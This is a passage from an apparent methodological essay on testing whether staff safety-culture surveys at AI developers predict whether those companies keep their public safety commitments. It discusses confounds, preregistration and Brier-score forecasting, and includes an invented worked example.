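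These results suggest that a researcher should ignore what a developer's framework says about its culture and ask the staff whether they trust their leaders. But business performance is a poor measure of whether a company keeps its safety promises, since keeping an expensive promise may reduce performance. Klein (2013), in *Guiso, Sapienza, and Zingales on Corporate Culture*, also notes that the data come from a single period, so they can't show whether a good culture made companies successful or success made employees think well of their managers. Employees of an AI developer whose shares have risen sharply may rate its leaders generously on everything, including safety.

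### Surveys and grades for AI developers

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a nonprofit that works to protect AI employees who raise concerns. It is surveying staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI about which concerns they could raise, what stops them from doing so, and how their employers evaluate the concerns. The survey was still open in June 2026, and AIWI planned to publish a report.

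The report probably won't contain a culture score for each company, because AIWI tells respondents that it doesn't compare or rank companies, and they don't have to name their employer. This gives respondents less reason to flatter or punish their employer, which should make their answers more honest, but it also rules out the comparison between companies needed to test whether culture predicts adherence. AIWI could perhaps calculate separate averages for the companies that enough respondents named, but publishing them might break its promise not to compare companies.

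Voluntary surveys can also mislead when many people don't answer. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2022) describes a 2019 survey of the safety office at the US Federal Aviation Administration. About a quarter of the 7,000 staff responded, and nearly half of those disagreed that the agency makes data-driven safety decisions regardless of outside pressure. Depending on what the other three-quarters thought, the share of all staff who disagreed could have been between about 12% and 87%.

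The Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026 grades individual companies, but it surveys the companies rather than their staff, so the answers are official. Axios reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond. Three of these four got failing grades, and none of the five companies that responded did. The companies that didn't respond may be less safe, or the reviewers may have marked them down because they knew less about them. Mistral objected that the method penalizes companies that release their model weights and let customers choose their own safety controls. If Mistral is right, the grade partly reflects a company's business model.

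Neither the survey nor the index tests whether culture predicts adherence, and none of the studies from other industries used adherence to public promises as the outcome.

### Measures that already count broken promises

Using the institute's grades as a culture measure to predict adherence would be partly circular. The reviewers criticized four companies for weakening their commitments to pause. If they also lowered those companies' grades for this reason, then finding that companies with low grades had weakened more commitments would only show that the grades already took the weakening into account.

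Making a commitment can also raise a company's grade. In the July 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute (2025) assessed how much of its whistleblowing policy each company had made public. Its evidence for Anthropic included a voluntary commitment in the company's safety framework. Comparing this grade with Anthropic's adherence would therefore use the same commitment in both measures.

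Before testing whether the institute's grades predict adherence, the researcher should remove every indicator that concerns promises and recalculate the grades. This is necessary even if the test uses this year's grades to predict next year's adherence. Suppose an index gives 30% of its weight to last year's adherence and 70% to a survey that measures nothing. Companies that broke promises last year will tend to break them again, for whatever reason, so the index will predict next year's record and the survey will wrongly appear to be predictive. If the institute doesn't publish enough detail to recalculate its grades, they can't serve as the culture measure.

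A survey can have the same flaw in a single question. Employees who rate the statement "This company keeps its public safety commitments" are scoring the outcome, so their answers belong in a different part of the analysis. Beus and colleagues had four experts read 29 safety questionnaires and mark the questions that weren't about safety climate. The most common of these were about how dangerous the job was. Questionnaires with more marked questions had stronger correlations with past injuries, presumably because people who have seen injuries call their work dangerous. A few outside readers could check an AI developer's survey in the same way and mark every question that refers to the company's promises or to news about the company.

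The outcome can also be contaminated. NRC inspectors sometimes label a finding, for example as showing that staff at the plant don't feel free to raise concerns. That label is a judgment about culture, so one would expect it to correlate with survey answers about the same thing. Coders of AI promises should therefore record what the company did and leave judgments about its culture to others.

### Breaches that lower the survey score

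A broken promise can cause a bad survey result. In the pooled studies, group climate correlated slightly more strongly with injuries before the survey (−0.29) than with injuries after it (−0.24). Beus and colleagues call the difference very small, but conclude that employees probably revise their view of an organization after an injury. The FAA survey has the same problem because it followed two crashes of the Boeing 737 Max. The staff who complained about pressure from industry may have held that view for years or formed it after the crashes.

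Surveying staff before the promises fall due isn't quite enough, because an earlier breach can lower the score. For example, a developer short of security engineers might break a security promise in March. The news upsets its staff, and its score drops from 4.1 to 3.5 in an April survey. If it breaks another security promise in September because it still hasn't hired anyone, the April score will seem to have predicted that breach, even though the shortage caused both.

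The remedy is to compare forecasts based on the company's record with and without the survey. Anyone who knew about the March breach would already have been less confident that the company would keep its September commitment, so the survey has predictive value only if adding it makes the forecast more accurate.

Staff may also know before the public does that their company will break a promise. A security team that is six months behind schedule in January knows that it will miss a March deadline, and its answers to a January survey will probably reflect this. Such a survey would give useful warning, but it would be measuring inside information rather than culture. Researchers can check for this by analysing promises due in the first three months after the survey separately from later ones.

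Beus and colleagues found that safety climate predicted injuries less well when researchers counted injuries over a longer period, perhaps because the climate had changed by then. The average period was about nine months. AI developers replace executives and rewrite frameworks quickly, so a survey from two years ago is probably of little use. Repeating the survey every six months would be better.

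### Setting up the test

The researcher first measures safety culture, and can supplement a survey with interviews or focus groups. According to the National Academies' report, surveys alone don't reliably reveal the beliefs that members of an organization take for granted. Interviews or focus groups can reveal those beliefs, but the interviewers must also turn their impressions into scores before the promises fall due. The researcher then fixes the list of promises and the scoring rules. If the test includes the White House accord, both must be fixed before the milestones of December 2026 and January 2027. Later, coders who haven't seen the culture scores decide which promises the companies kept.

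The researcher also writes down two forecasts of the chance that the company will keep each promise. The baseline forecast uses only the company's past adherence, how demanding the promise is, and how close its competitors are. The culture-based forecast adds the culture score. For promises that only executives can keep, the score should come from the staff's ratings of their leaders.

Both forecasts should come from formulas that the researcher fixes in advance and fits only to older promises. If a well-informed person makes the culture-based forecasts by hand, news and gossip will influence them, and the researcher will wrongly credit the survey with what that person already knew. The formula can be as simple as adding ten percentage points to the baseline for each point by which the company's culture score exceeds the average. With so few companies, a much more elaborate formula would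 mostly fit noise in the old data.

Correlating companies' culture scores with their adherence rates would be unlikely to detect a realistic link, although it would be easier to explain. With twelve companies, a correlation must reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation is 0.3, a researcher would need about 85 companies to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Forecasting whether each promise will be kept makes better use of the data, because it can also show whether the measure distinguishes between promises made by the same company.

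A company's releases come from the same leaders, so their outcomes are not independent. If twelve developers release 200 models, the researcher should calculate the uncertainty by company rather than by release.

### An invented forecast

Suppose a company has kept 70% of its past promises and has four more due next year. The baseline forecast is a 70% chance that each will be kept. The third promise is to delay a model if a security review isn't finished, and the culture survey found that the staff involved doubt their leaders would accept the delay. The culture-based forecasts for the four promises are 90%, 80%, 40% and 70%. A year later, the company has broken the third promise and kept the others.

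The Brier score measures how accurate such forecasts were. It is the average squared difference between each forecast and its outcome, counting a kept promise as 1 and a broken one as 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Promise | Outcome | Baseline | Squared error | Culture-based | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kept | 70% | 0.09 | 90% | 0.01 |
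| 2 | Kept | 70% | 0.09 | 80% | 0.04 |
| 3 | Broken | 70% | 0.49 | 40% | 0.16 |
| 4 | Kept | 70% | 0.09 | 70% | 0.09 |
| Brier score | | | 0.19 | | 0.075 |

The culture-based forecasts look far better, but most of the improvement comes from the third promise. If the company had kept that one too, the baseline would have scored 0.09 and the culture-based forecasts 0.125, so using the survey would have made the forecasts worse. Luck could easily have produced the original result. Even if every promise had a 70% chance of being kept, regardless of the survey results, the culture-based forecasts would still score better than the baseline about 27% of the time.

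The baseline in this example is also too easy to beat, because it ignores how demanding the promises are. A panel that had never seen the survey might have noticed that delaying a model is expensive and given the four promises a 90%, 80%, 45% and 70% chance of being kept. These forecasts would score 0.086, almost as good as 0.075, so nearly all of the improvement over the baseline would come from the panel's judgment rather than the survey.

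The number of promises a researcher needs depends on how well the culture measure predicts which ones are kept. Suppose it correctly sorts promises into two equal groups, one with an 85% chance of being kept and the other with a 55% chance, while the baseline gives every promise 70%. Such a measure would be very useful, but it would improve the Brier score by only about 0.02 on average. The researcher would need roughly 260 independent promises to have an 80% chance of showing that the improvement wasn't luck. The accord's 24 firm milestones are far too few, especially since only six companies made them.

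### Results that would count against the measure

The researcher should decide in advance the smallest improvement in Brier score that would matter, for example 0.01. If the whole plausible range for the improvement falls below 0.01, the culture measure has failed to predict adherence in any useful way. If the range runs from −0.02 to 0.04, the test is inconclusive. The researcher should publish the threshold before anyone knows the results, because people who sell culture surveys will be tempted to call a failure inconclusive, and their critics will be tempted to call an inconclusive result a failure.

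Badly overconfident forecasts would also count against the measure. Suppose the culture-based formula gave each of 50 promises a 90% chance of being kept, mostly because the companies had excellent survey scores, and the companies kept only 35. If the forecasts were right and the promises independent, the chance of 35 or fewer being kept would be less than one in a thousand. A regulator who had relied on those scores would have trusted the wrong companies, even if the formula did well on other promises.

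The main test should use voluntary promises that the panel rated as hard. Fewer promises will qualify, so this test will take longer, perhaps several years.

A survey with 40 questions will nearly always contain a few that would have predicted the results well. If the overall score fails to predict adherence but the question about whether leaders would delay a launch does predict it, the researcher can't count that as a success for the survey. She can use that question alone to forecast next year's results and see whether it works again.
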